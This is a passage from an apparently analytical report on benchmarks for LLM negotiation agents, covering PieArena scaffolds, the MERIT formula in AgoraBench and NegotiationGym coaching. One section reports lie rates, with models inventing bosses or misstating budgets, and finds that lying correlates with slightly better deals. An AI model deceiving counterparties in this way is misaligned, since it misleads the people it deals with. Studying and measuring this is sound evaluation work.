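Those averages include only negotiations that ended in a verified agreement, meaning that both agents submitted the same terms and the terms broke no hard constraint. The scaffold reduced these agreements from 240 to 222 out of 260. The last column of the table below is recalculated from the published averages and deal counts, with each failed negotiation counted as a total pie of zero, as in Zhu and colleagues' definition.

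| Model | Average pie when a deal was reached | Verified deals out of 20 | Average pie with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 → 0.970 | 19 → 19 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 → 0.903 | 19 → 20 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 → 0.962 | 19 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 → 0.860 | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

With the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 makes better deals and more of them. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash make better deals but fewer of them, and their overall results get worse. Across all 13 models, the average goes from 0.79 to 0.78, so the scaffold's benefit disappears. Some of the failures may be clerical, such as when two agents agree on a salary but fill in different start dates. Those failures would be less interesting as examples of bargaining, though the user would still have no deal.

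Zhu and colleagues also tested the summary without the plan, using 12 of the models. The summary alone significantly improved the deals of three models, and the full scaffold improved those of six. They measured the size of each improvement with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random scaffolded result beats a random ordinary one, minus the chance of the reverse. Adding the plan to the summary raised delta from 0.10 to 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.22 to 0.78 for Grok-3, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

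The planning prompt gives the models advice as well as time to think, so the extra thinking may not fully explain the result. It tells them to trade away issues that matter little to their own side and a lot to the other, which is the standard way to increase the two sides' combined payoff. In the example above, this advice would turn the recruiter's favorite deal into the best joint one, provided the recruiter got something in return. The prompt therefore describes a good way to raise the measure without disclosing it. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the reasoning, an evaluator would need a version that asks for a plan of the same length but gives no hints about trading.

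*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) suggests that such hints do not always work. It studied models bargaining over several terms at once. When a model had information about the other side's preferences, it modeled them accurately and early in its reasoning, but did not reliably get a better deal. Models often offered what the other side wanted without asking for something they valued themselves, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring models to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual messages look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient.

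The two studies' results may differ because PieArena's plan covers the whole round, from the opening anchor to when to accept, while stating a trade covers only one step. Alternatively, PieArena's gains may depend on its particular scenarios. Either way, an evaluator comparing a formula prompt with a bare one has to account for any trading advice in the formula prompt, as well as for the extra reasoning.

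### Rankings depend on the opponent

To rank the models against each other, Zhu and colleagues paired each one with every other model in both roles, six times per role in each of three scenarios. They then estimated a skill number θ for each model. Setting aside who speaks first and which role each model has, the expected pie share of model *i* against model *j* is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

Without the scaffold, GPT-5 has the highest θ, at 0.22, and ERNIE 4.5 the lowest, at −0.36. The formula gives GPT-5 an expected 64% of the pie when the two negotiate. Roles matter almost as much. In the price-haggling scenario, one role gets about 62% of the pie when the models are equally skilled, so the estimates have to correct for role.

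In the scaffolded ranking, every model has the scaffold. The table shows how some of the ranks changed.

| Model | Several issues: ordinary → scaffolded | Price only: ordinary → scaffolded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 → 4 | 11 → 11 |
| Grok-3 | 3 → 1 | 9 → 8 |
| GPT-5 | 4 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 → 10 | 3 → 7 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 12 → 7 | 13 → 13 |

Claude Opus 4.5's average share fell from 59% to 51% because its opponents had the scaffold too, not because it got worse at negotiating over several issues. One side's share of the pie can rise only if the other's falls, so a ranking by share cannot show whether all the models improved together. Many of the differences are also small compared with their margins of error, particularly in the middle of the table.

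The same model can also rank differently on the two measures. In one of the job scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first by pie share without the scaffold. In the other, when it negotiated with a copy of itself, it produced a smaller total pie than all but two of the 13 models. The two scenarios are similar but not identical, so their differences may explain part of the contrast.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain bargaining, takes a similar view of rankings. GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the surplus as a buyer when the seller was another copy of itself. The study treats that figure as the result of two agents with the same habits, not as a fixed property of the model as a buyer. It also ran 1,440 negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, with each model in both roles, and all ended in agreement.

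Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate with business students to buy a small property, and it took 60% of the $200,000 surplus. Its average gain was about $116,000 without the scaffold and $125,000 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 54% against GPT-5 with the scaffold, a result not significantly different from an even split. The students had been taught that kind of negotiation immediately beforehand.

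In another Yale study, researchers ran 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which comes out ahead when two AI agents bargain. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported the study on December 5, based on a university news roundup. The report doesn't name the models, the researchers or their paper, and it doesn't describe the agents' instructions, so it is unclear whether the agents knew only their own payoffs or also the measure that decided the winner. The study's figures don't match PieArena's, although several of PieArena's researchers are also at Yale.

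### Lies that the payoff does not record

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read the transcripts alongside both sides' private instructions and count the lies. Lies include inventing a boss who has refused a request and misstating one's own budget or walk-away payoff, but not vague remarks such as "budget is tight". Many people would consider some of these lies ordinary bluffing, so the lie rate measures false statements more than unusual misconduct.

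Without the scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32. Grok-4 told about 11 and still got good results. These figures depend on the judge. When GPT-5 was the judge, its counts correlated fairly well with those of two human readers (0.755, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but eight model judges agreed only weakly with each other.

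Most models lied more when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6 lies per 100 messages in the scenarios with several issues to 47 in the price scenario. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments about a single price rest mostly on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival quote. Gemini 3 Pro lied less in the price scenario, where its rate fell from 48 to 24.

If anything, the side that lied more did slightly better. In 3,270 deals over several issues, Zhu and colleagues found that a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about 3 percentage points more of the pie on average, after controlling for which models were playing. This is only a correlation, and one lie per message is a large gap. A more typical gap is associated with a gain of less than 2 points.

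The scaffold also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate from 27 to 19 per 100 messages and raised GPT-4.1's from 33 to 46. Despite lying more, GPT-4.1 got a smaller average share in both the price scenario and the scenarios with several issues.

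## A buyer given the evaluator's formula in its prompt

PieArena's negotiators worked from their own payoffs. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, went further and put the whole scoring formula into a buyer's prompt. In their benchmark, BargainArena, one language model haggles with another over nine consumer products, and a metric called HAMBA scores the buyer. In the 2026 paper that supplied the camera example, Oh and colleagues renamed the benchmark AgoraBench and the metric MERIT, and tested newer models. Both papers use the same formula, weights and buyer's prompt, so "MERIT" below refers to the metric in either paper.

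The markets range from plain haggling to versions where the agents may deceive each other, the seller has a monopoly or a bad reputation, or the buyer can pay in installments. In some markets the seller has only the product the buyer wants, and in others it also has three similar ones. Each pair of models negotiates ten times over each product in each market.

### Three parts and their weights

The formula is

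MERIT = 1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049 × AR

CS, or consumer surplus, is the buyer's share of the zone of possible agreement: (limit − price) / (limit − cost). NP, or negotiation power, is how far the buyer moved the seller from the asking price toward cost: (asking price − price) / (asking price − cost). AR, or acquisition ratio, is how closely the product bought resembles the one the buyer wanted. Oh and colleagues use a model to turn each product's text into a list of numbers, then measure how similar the two lists are. Buying the wanted product gives an AR of 1. The weights add up to 3, so the highest possible score is 3.

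AR is a rough measure of what a person wants. For a buyer who wants a flagship smartphone, a budget phone scores 0.77 and a gaming phone 0.74, though many people would rank the gaming phone higher. Every substitute for each of the nine products scores at least 0.56.

The weights come from a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read 20 pairs of negotiations and chose the one that was better for the buyer. In the first ten pairs, both buyers bought the same product, and in the other ten they bought different ones. Oh and colleagues then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn choices between pairs into scores. If ΔCS, ΔNP and ΔAR are the differences between the first negotiation and the second, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

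1 / (1 + e^−(α·ΔCS + β·ΔNP + γ·ΔAR))

They chose the α, β and γ that made the participants' actual choices most likely, then scaled them to add up to 3.

In 2025, Oh and colleagues reported that the fitted metric predicts people's choices better than profit alone does, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.68. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result supports including AR but provides little evidence about the rest of the formula. When two buyers bought the same product, the one who paid less has the higher CS, NP and profit, so MERIT and profit can rank the two buyers differently only when the products differ.

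The participants may also have been selected for agreeing with the metric. The 2025 paper describes twenty participants, while the 2026 paper describes twenty for each of the nine products, 180 in all, and adds an attention check. Oh and colleagues kept only people who gave the expected answer to the first question, about which negotiation is better for the buyer, in at least seven of the ten same-product pairs. If that answer was itself the attention check, they removed some of the people whose preferences the metric would have failed to predict.

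### What the formula rewards

The buyer has a limit of $500, and the seller asks $550 for a camera that cost $400. If this is the camera the buyer wants, the formula gives these scores.

| Outcome | CS | NP | AR | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Deal at $420 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1 | 2.68 |
| Deal at $450 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Deal at $490 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.56 |
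| Deal at $500 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.40 |
| No deal | | | | 0 |

At $500 the buyer has no surplus, yet it scores almost half the maximum. Most of that score is the 1.10 points for AR, which in a market with one product is a bonus for closing a deal. The rest comes from moving the seller from $550 to $500.

The zero score for failed talks is in the appendices of both papers. Oh and colleagues justify it as the opportunity cost of an impasse and call it standard in economic analysis. Scoring no deal as zero is normal, but it is unusual that a deal with no surplus doesn't also score zero.

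A buyer that always paid its limit would score an average of 1.32 over the nine products, using the prices in the 2025 appendix. For a buyer that is sure to close a deal, only the range from 1.32 to 3.00 measures how well it bargains.

This makes the formula strongly favor caution. Suppose the seller comes down to $490. A buyer scored on its share of the zone should risk the deal by demanding $420 if the chance that the seller will agree is above one in eight. Under MERIT, accepting $490 scores 1.56 and a deal at $420 scores 2.68, so the buyer should demand $420 only if that chance is above 58%.

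The formula can reward overspending. At the full asking price of $550, which is $50 over the limit, CS is −0.5 and the total is still 0.60. Oh and colleagues (2025) describe CS as bounded between 0 and 1, and with that floor the total is 1.10. Both totals are higher than the zero for walking away. A buyer that follows its instructions won't go over the limit, but nothing in the formula prevents it.

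The survey can't justify the closing bonus. As Oh and colleagues describe them, all the pairs compare one purchase with another, so participants never said whether a pointless purchase is better than none. The fitting method couldn't have recovered this either, because it uses only differences between two negotiations, and any fixed bonus for closing cancels out. The weight on AR measures how much people mind getting the wrong product, but in a one-product market it becomes the penalty for failing to agree.

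With several products for sale, AR works as designed, but not always strongly enough. The seller in the 2025 price list also has a digital camera that cost the seller $300, with an asking price of $430 and an AR of 0.78. If the buyer settles halfway between asking price and cost, it scores 1.80 for the camera it wanted at $475 and 1.98 for the digital camera at $365, so a buyer that knows the formula has a reason to switch.

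### From the formula to an offer

The informed buyer's prompt begins "Use the following private reward function to guide your negotiation strategy", then gives the formula and defines each part. Oh and colleagues tell the buyer to estimate the seller's cost "as low as realistically possible", keep the talks going and avoid a failed deal. They also tell it to think through several possible paths in private, and they state that the maximum reward is 3. The prompt doesn't give the score if no deal is reached.

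Both papers call the method feedback, but the buyer never receives the evaluator's actual score. During the talks, it calculates the reward itself from a cost it has guessed. This report calls the method disclosure of the formula.

In one published example, a buyer revises its estimate of the seller's cost over two turns. It first assumes $300, which it calls "probably a bit low" but helpful for aiming at a good deal. On that assumption, buying at $450 would score 1.71 and buying at $400 would score 2.14. The seller then lowers its price by $50. The buyer takes this small concession as a sign of firmness and raises its estimate to $350, which changes the two scores to 1.88 and 2.44.

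The buyer can't choose between these offers from the formula alone, because a lower price always scores higher. It also needs to judge how likely the seller is to accept each one. Suppose the buyer gives $450 a 90% chance of acceptance and $400 a 50% chance (both figures are invented), and expects the talks to fail if the seller refuses. The expected score is then 1.70 for $450 and 1.22 for $400, so it should offer $450. With the same beliefs, a buyer scored only on its share of the zone should offer $400, which has an expected score of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for $450.

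The advice to guess low gives the buyer a reason to push for a better deal. A deal at $450 scores 2.20 if the camera cost $400, but it seems to be worth only 1.88 if the buyer believes the camera cost $350. In the published excerpts, Gemini 1.5 Pro calculates CS and NP correctly under both assumptions. It doesn't multiply them by the weights, so these excerpts are no evidence that the particular weights affected its offers.

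### The two baselines

Oh and colleagues compare the informed buyer with two others. The first uses the prompting method of *ReAct* (2022), in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions. In each turn, this buyer writes a private thought, a message to the seller and a formal action (make an offer, reject, accept or quit). It can therefore already reason privately, but its prompt lacks the formula and everything that accompanies it.

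The buyer may also lack a clear goal. The published example of a buyer's prompt, for a market with four cameras, states the budget and says that the buyer is eager to get a DSLR. It allows the buyer to be cunning and to walk away. Apart from the rule against exceeding the budget, nothing in the prompt indicates that a lower price is better. The seller's prompt, by contrast, sets the task of reaching a deal "with the price as high as possible in limited turns".

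A prompt can supply the missing goal without a formula. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tells a buyer with almost the same reply format to "spend as little money as possible, not just reaching your budget". A baseline with that instruction would have been a fairer comparison for the informed buyer. Because the baseline lacks it, some of the formula's apparent benefit may come from telling the buyer that price matters.

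The second baseline, OG-Narrator, takes pricing away from the model. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, designed it after finding that language models open too high. On their benchmark of 930 Amazon products, the average first bid ranged from 81% to 100% of the buyer's budget, depending on the model, which leaves little to gain. In OG-Narrator, a program sets each offer and the model only puts it into words. With budget B and a maximum of t_m turns, the offer in turn t is

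p = (0.5 + 0.5 × t / t_m) × B

The buyer's offers start at half the budget and rise in equal steps to the full budget. The buyer accepts if the seller's price is no higher than p.

Xia and colleagues report that this simple rule raised deal rates from 27% to 89% against the sellers of the time. With it, even Phi-2, a small model not trained for conversation, could make a profit against a ChatGPT seller. Their metric is the buyer's profit divided by the difference between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost. It gives zero for no deal and adds no bonus for closing one.

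The same schedule is less suitable for AgoraBench. The camera's buyer would open at $250 and wouldn't reach the seller's cost of $400 until 60% of the turns had gone. Across the nine products, the cost averages 70% of the buyer's limit, so the offers reach it after about 40% of the turns. On Xia and colleagues' products, the cost averages about 64% of the budget, and the offers reach it after 28% of the turns. An AgoraBench seller therefore receives more offers below its cost. Oh and colleagues report that talks with Gemini 1.5 Pro run long and end in an impasse, while DeepSeek v3.2 leaves early.

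### Scores and deal rates

The older buyers were five GPT and Gemini models, all negotiating with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the seller. In the 2026 paper, giving them the formula raised their average in one-product markets from 1.160 to 1.576, compared with 1.060 for OG-Narrator. With several products, the buyers given the formula again averaged 1.576, compared with 1.360 for ReAct and 1.414 for OG-Narrator.

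The one-product baselines are not the same as in 2025, however.

| Buyer, one product | ReAct, 2025 | ReAct, 2026 | With formula, 2025 | With formula, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.120 | 1.127 | 1.606 | 1.662 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.393 | 1.143 | 1.450 | 1.450 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.030 | 1.248 | 1.470 | 1.510 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.708 | 1.354 | 1.760 | 1.841 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.345 | 0.929 | 1.424 | 1.418 |
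| Average | 1.319 | 1.160 | 1.542 | 1.576 |

The average gain rose from 0.22 in 2025 to 0.42 in 2026, mostly because the baseline fell. The gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.05 to 0.49.

The new baselines may come from a different experiment. In 2025, Oh and colleagues also ran a tournament in which all five models negotiated with one another. Averaging its one-product markets gives 1.248 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.354 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.929 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are exactly the 2026 baselines. Flash's deal rate in the tournament, 63.2%, also matches. GPT-4o mini is close, at 1.140, but GPT-4o doesn't match. If the baselines did come from the tournament, the 2026 comparison compares a baseline buyer that faced several different sellers with an informed buyer that faced only one.

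Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to be an unusually easy seller to close with. According to the 2025 leaderboard, Flash closed 95.6% of its one-product deals with that seller without the formula. The informed Flash closed 99.8%. If the uninformed Flash was already closing nearly all its deals with this seller, comparing the informed Flash with a buyer that failed in more than a third of its negotiations overstates the formula's effect. The smaller gain from 2025 is probably the better estimate.

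The 2025 figures are inconsistent. GPT-4o mini's baseline is 1.393 in the main comparison but 1.707 in the leaderboard, although both use Gemini 1.5 Pro as the seller. If 1.707 is right, the formula made this model perform worse. The leaderboard also lists the model's average deal rate without the formula as 98.2%. According to the paper's introduction, the formula raised that rate by 14.4%, which would put it above 100%.

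GPT-4o is a clearer case because its baseline barely changed. In 2025 it closed 75.9% of deals without the formula, averaged over both kinds of market, and the formula raised this by 19.3 percentage points. Its average score rose from 1.08 to 1.58. Divided by the deal rates, its score per closed deal rose from 1.43 to 1.66. GPT-4o thus got better prices and closed more deals, with the extra deals accounting for a little over half of the gain in average score.

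With newer models, closing deals is no longer the problem. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Oh and colleagues report results for three of these models in one-product markets, giving the buyer's profit in dollars and counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Buyer | Method | MERIT | Deal rate | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ReAct | 1.849 | 99.6% | $22.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | With formula | 2.027 | 99.1% | $30.70 |
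| GPT-5.1 | OG-Narrator | 1.423 | 50.4% | $25.10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | ReAct | 1.675 | 100% | $14.40 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | With formula | 1.874 | 99.8% | $24.10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | OG-Narrator | 0.333 | 12.2% | $6.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct | 1.457 | 99.8% | $6.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With formula | 1.778 | 99.8% | $19.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OG-Narrator | 1.856 | 67.1% | $40.60 |

The formula raised the average MERIT of these three from 1.660 to 1.893 and hardly affected how often they closed a deal, so nearly all of the gain came from lower prices. Two open-weight models gained less against a DeepSeek v3.2 seller, with gpt-oss-120b rising from 1.318 to 1.391 and gpt-oss-20b from 1.325 to 1.413.

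None of the informed buyers bargained especially hard. The gap between the buyer's limit and the cost averages about $77 across the nine products. GPT-5.1 captured 40% of that gap with the formula and 29% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 26% with it and 8% without. Sonnet's baseline score of 1.457, out of a maximum of 3, was only slightly above the 1.32 that a buyer would have scored by always paying its limit.

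Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with OG-Narrator than with the formula. The MERIT scores differ only slightly, but OG-Narrator earned twice as much despite losing a third of the deals. With GPT-5.1, OG-Narrator earned more than ReAct, $25.10 against $22.50, yet its MERIT score was 0.43 lower. A user who wanted to save money would therefore prefer the buyer with the lower MERIT score.

OG-Narrator sets the same prices whichever model words the offers. If the three buyers faced the same seller, the gap between DeepSeek's 12% deal rate and Sonnet's 67% must come mainly from how they worded those offers. On that reading, Sonnet words offers persuasively but chooses poor prices when it sets them itself, and the formula fixes only part of that problem.

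### The formula and the advice around it

Besides the formula, the informed buyer's prompt contains a goal, a tactic (assume a low cost), a warning against failed deals and an instruction to keep estimating the seller's position. Any of these could lower the price without the formula. The scaffold in PieArena, which used only planning instructions, improved some models' deals.

Oh and colleagues tested their second prompt, which has questions about the seller but no formula, alone and together with the first. The table gives the MERIT scores from both papers. The ReAct column has the 2025 baselines, which the 2026 paper kept in this table but changed in its main one.

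| Buyer and market | ReAct | Seller questions | Formula | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one product | 1.120 | 1.636 | 1.606 | 1.652 |
| GPT-4o, several products | 1.045 | 1.572 | 1.563 | 1.606 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one product | 1.708 | 1.832 | 1.760 | 1.792 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, several products | 1.638 | 1.774 | 1.768 | 1.819 |
| Average | 1.378 | 1.704 | 1.674 | 1.717 |

In all four rows, the questions about the seller did at least as well as the formula. Adding the formula to the questions raised the average by only 0.01 and lowered the score in one row. Differences this small are well within the experiments' noise.

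Oh and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the opponent is crucial and that the formula naturally encourages it. This reading is reasonable, but it also means that an evaluator could have obtained nearly all of the improvement without disclosing anything about the score. The gain is therefore poor evidence that knowing the formula helps these two models.

The questions were modeled on informed buyers' negotiations, so they may include some of what those buyers learned from the formula. This seems unlikely to matter much, since the questions don't give any weights or mention a bonus for closing. Advice to consider a seller's costs is also common in bargaining.

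The other evidence for this mechanism is weaker. Oh and colleagues counted the sentences in GPT-4o's private thoughts, in ten negotiations, that mentioned the seller's costs or profits or predicted its next move. They found 21 of 82 with the formula and 1 of 48 with ReAct. The formula prompt tells the buyer to keep estimating the seller's cost, so this difference mostly shows that GPT-4o followed instructions. GPT-4o also wrote far more with the formula, and the extra length might have helped by itself.

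Thinking about the other side doesn't always help, either. Cosentino and colleagues had models negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, such as price, color and warranty, and sometimes gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse than with no information and the buyer did better. The seller had used the list to accommodate the buyer. In AgoraBench, a buyer can use an estimate of the seller's cost directly to decide how low to go, but with ten terms, an agent also has to work out what to ask for in return.

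Perhaps the informed buyer simply opens lower. Opening offers strongly influenced the final terms in the car negotiations, and Oh and colleagues saw a similar effect with the camera. When they lowered the seller's asking price from $550 to $520, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $432 instead of $445, and when the buyer made the first offer, it paid $423. A buyer that assumes a cost of $300 has good reason to start low. If lower opening offers explain the gain, one sentence of advice about them might replace the formula, at least for price haggling.

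### Profit, a model judge and a fine-tuned buyer

Oh and colleagues (2026) address the worry that improvement on MERIT might be "an artifact of the metric" mainly with the table of prices and profits above. For all three newer buyers, profit rose along with MERIT while the deal rate stayed level, so these buyers saved more money rather than simply collecting the bonus for closing.

Profit is a weak held-out metric here, though. For a single product, once there is a deal, a change in price moves MERIT and profit in the same direction, so a buyer that raised one could hardly avoid raising the other. The two can diverge only through how often negotiations fail, as OG-Narrator's results show. Higher profit is good evidence that the user benefits, but it doesn't show whether the buyer became better at bargaining or had just now been told to care about price.

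As a second check, Oh and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3 27B, compare pairs of negotiations by a GPT-4o buyer and choose the one more favorable to the buyer. It chose the informed buyer over OG-Narrator about 85% of the time on average, and over ReAct between 70% and 83% of the time, depending on the market. The judge didn't have the formula, so its choices are some evidence that the gain isn't confined to the formula's scores.

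But the judge could see the price and whether there was a deal, which are also the main inputs to MERIT. The question it was asked came from the survey that set MERIT's weights. In the published example, it could even read the seller's private thoughts, including the lowest price the seller would take. A judge that always chose the cheaper purchase would probably have reached similar verdicts, and those verdicts would add no information to the profit figures.

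The third check uses a buyer trained without the formula. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on negotiations that people in the survey had preferred. The seller was DeepSeek v3.2.

| gpt-oss-20b as buyer | One product: MERIT (deal rate) | Several products: MERIT (deal rate) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.325 (89.3%) | 0.986 (65.3%) |
| With formula | 1.413 (91.3%) | 1.410 (86.6%) |
| Fine-tuned | 1.332 (89.6%) | 1.459 (93.1%) |

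With one product, the training barely helped. With several, the fine-tuned buyer scored slightly higher than the buyer with the formula, but only because it closed more deals. Its score per closed deal was 1.57, against 1.63 with the formula. A buyer can therefore reach a high score without seeing the formula, which fits the results for the seller questions. However, the experiment is circular as a check on MERIT, because the same people's preferences shaped both the training examples and the metric.

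A better held-out metric would depend on something other than price and closing. For example, the informed buyers could negotiate with people, whose patience differs from a model's. Oh and colleagues report that models sometimes succeed with moves that a human seller would probably reject. In one negotiation over a bicycle, GPT-4o mini offered $350, received a counteroffer of $375, lowered its offer to $340, and still got a deal. A prompt that encourages low offers could look very good against sellers that tolerate such moves.

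### The same steps with a different formula

None of these experiments changes only the formula in the prompt, so none isolates the effect of disclosing the formula. A control for this would give two buyers the same instructions to estimate the seller's cost, compare possible deals and think privately, but would give one buyer MERIT and the other a different scoring rule. The evaluator would then score both buyers under both rules.

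The scoring rules have to recommend different actions. Swapping the weights on CS and NP would not achieve this with one product, because both parts reward a lower price. Removing the closing bonus would change what the buyer should do. Suppose the seller offers $490 and the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance the seller will agree to $420. A buyer scored only on its share of the zone should demand $420, while a MERIT buyer should accept $490. Over many negotiations, the buyer without the bonus should close less often and pay less when it does.

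If each buyer does best under its own rule, the models are using the formula. If both buyers close deals equally often and at the same prices, the gain comes from the shared instructions and the formula adds little. The seller questions already suggest the second result for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models such as GPT-5.1, which Oh and colleagues' ablation doesn't include, might make better use of the formula's details.

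The simplest version would vary only the score for failed talks, which the current prompt leaves out. An evaluator could tell one buyer that failing to reach a deal scores 0 and another that it scores 1.5. Buying the camera for $500 scores 1.40, so the second buyer should refuse that price, and the first should accept it if the seller won't go lower.

Markets with several products allow a similar test. Under the current weights, a buyer that settles halfway between asking price and cost scores higher for the cheaper digital camera than for the DSLR it set out to buy. Raising the weight on AR from 1.1 to 3 makes the DSLR score higher. A buyer that uses the formula should then stay with the DSLR more often, while one that has only learned to haggle should choose the same camera under either set of weights.

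## Feedback on the score between negotiations: NegotiationGym

The informed buyer in AgoraBench estimates its reward during the talks but never receives its actual score. In Mangla and colleagues' laptop experiment with NegotiationGym, the agents don't get the evaluator's formula, but a coach receives the actual score after each sale and gives advice for the next one.

### The coaching loop

A coached agent goes through the same steps for every laptop:

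1. A buyer and a seller, both running on GPT-4o, negotiate a price.
2. A program calculates each side's utility from that price.
3. The coach, also GPT-4o, reads the transcript, the coached side's private limit, its own earlier advice and the utility, which comes with a label such as "poor" or "great".
4. The coach writes one new sentence of strategy, and the program adds it to the coached side's prompt.
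5. The two sides negotiate over the next laptop, with new limits.

The negotiator sees only the advice, not the score. Each sentence of advice has to name a recognized tactic, such as anchoring, and may not mention specific prices, names or budgets. The ban on specifics is sensible because it stops the coach from passing on what the last laptop sold for. By the twentieth negotiation, the prompt contains 19 sentences of advice. The loop doesn't remove sentences that made the results worse, though an automated prompt search could.

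This kind of coaching comes from *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), in which models haggled over a balloon. After each round, a critic model gave one player three suggestions, while the other player started again with no memory of the talks.

### Twenty laptops in four modes

For each laptop, the program draws an asking price between $900 and $1,400. The seller's floor, its reservation value, is $100 to $300 below that. The buyer's budget is at least $50 above the floor and at least $50 below the asking price, so some price always suits both sides, but the buyer can never afford the asking price. The zone of possible agreement, the range between the floor and the budget, averages $100.

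Mangla and colleagues compared four modes: no coaching, a coached buyer, a coached seller, and coaching for both. They ran 20 negotiations in each mode with a limit of 20 turns, and repeated the comparison with a limit of 10 turns.

With 20 turns, every negotiation ended in a deal. The buyer did best, and the seller worst, when only the buyer had a coach. Coaching only the seller had the opposite effect, but the seller's utility was only slightly higher than with no coaching. When both had coaches, the results were more balanced.

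With 10 turns, every mode had some failed negotiations. Coaching only the seller gave the seller more of the surplus, but many negotiations ended without a deal, and more value went unclaimed than in any other mode. Fu and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off, in which coached players got better prices but reached deals less often.

Coaching both sides produced the fewest failures. Mangla and colleagues call this an emergent by-product, since the agents don't know the turn limit. But the coaches were told how to recognize a failed negotiation and, in that case, to focus on reaching "a good deal faster next time", so they were asking for speed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the coach had the same instruction when only the seller was coached, and that mode did worst.

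These results are preliminary. The experiment used one model, and Mangla and colleagues report no significance tests and warn that outcomes vary between runs. The 20 negotiations in a coached mode are also not independent, because each coached prompt builds on the one before. They are closer to a single observation of how an agent learns than to 20 separate observations of bargaining. If the coach gives bad advice after the second laptop, for example, that advice carries over into the other 18 negotiations.

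Random price draws could also affect the comparison. If each mode drew its own prices, the average zone would typically differ by about $14 between two modes, a large gap relative to the $100 average. On *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving every model the same limits, counterpart types and random draws.

The published curves also make learning hard to see because they show the average utility over all negotiations so far. The last point still includes the utility from the first laptop sale, which came before any coaching. If a buyer's utility doubled from 0.03 to 0.06 halfway through, its curve would end at only 0.045.

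### Two measures that disagree

The buyer's coach receives a utility of (budget − price) / budget. Mangla and colleagues also report each side's surplus share. The buyer's share is (asking price − price) / (asking price − floor), which is the same formula as negotiation power in MERIT and doesn't include the buyer's budget.

The table shows what happens with an asking price of $1,200, a floor of $1,000 and a budget of $1,100.

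| Outcome | Buyer's utility | Buyer's surplus share | Buyer's share of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $1,000 | 0.091 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deal at $1,050 | 0.045 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Deal at $1,100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Deal at $1,150 | −0.045 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $1,100 the buyer has paid its full budget and gained nothing, yet both sides have a surplus share of 0.5, so the deal looks like an even split. Across the whole experiment, a buyer that always paid its full budget would also have an expected surplus share of 0.5. If the two sides actually divided the zone equally, the shares would average 0.75 for the buyer and 0.25 for the seller.

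The two shares add up to 1 for a deal at any price, so a mode's average shares add up to its deal rate. The finding that the 20-turn negotiations used all the surplus therefore means only that they all ended in a deal.

A buyer coached on surplus share would learn to avoid failed talks. Like MERIT, surplus share rewards a deal at the buyer's limit or even over its budget. The buyer would close nearly every deal and have a respectable surplus share, but its utility could be near zero or negative.

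A buyer coached on utility should take more risks, because a deal at its price limit is worth no more to it than no deal. It would pay less when it bought, but its surplus share could still fall if enough negotiations failed. Since the coaches in the experiment received utility scores, surplus share could serve as a held-out metric, though a weak one, because with no failed negotiations any cut in the price of a laptop raises both measures. The two could diverge more with 10 turns, but Mangla and colleagues report only surplus shares there.

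### Whether buyers gain more from coaching

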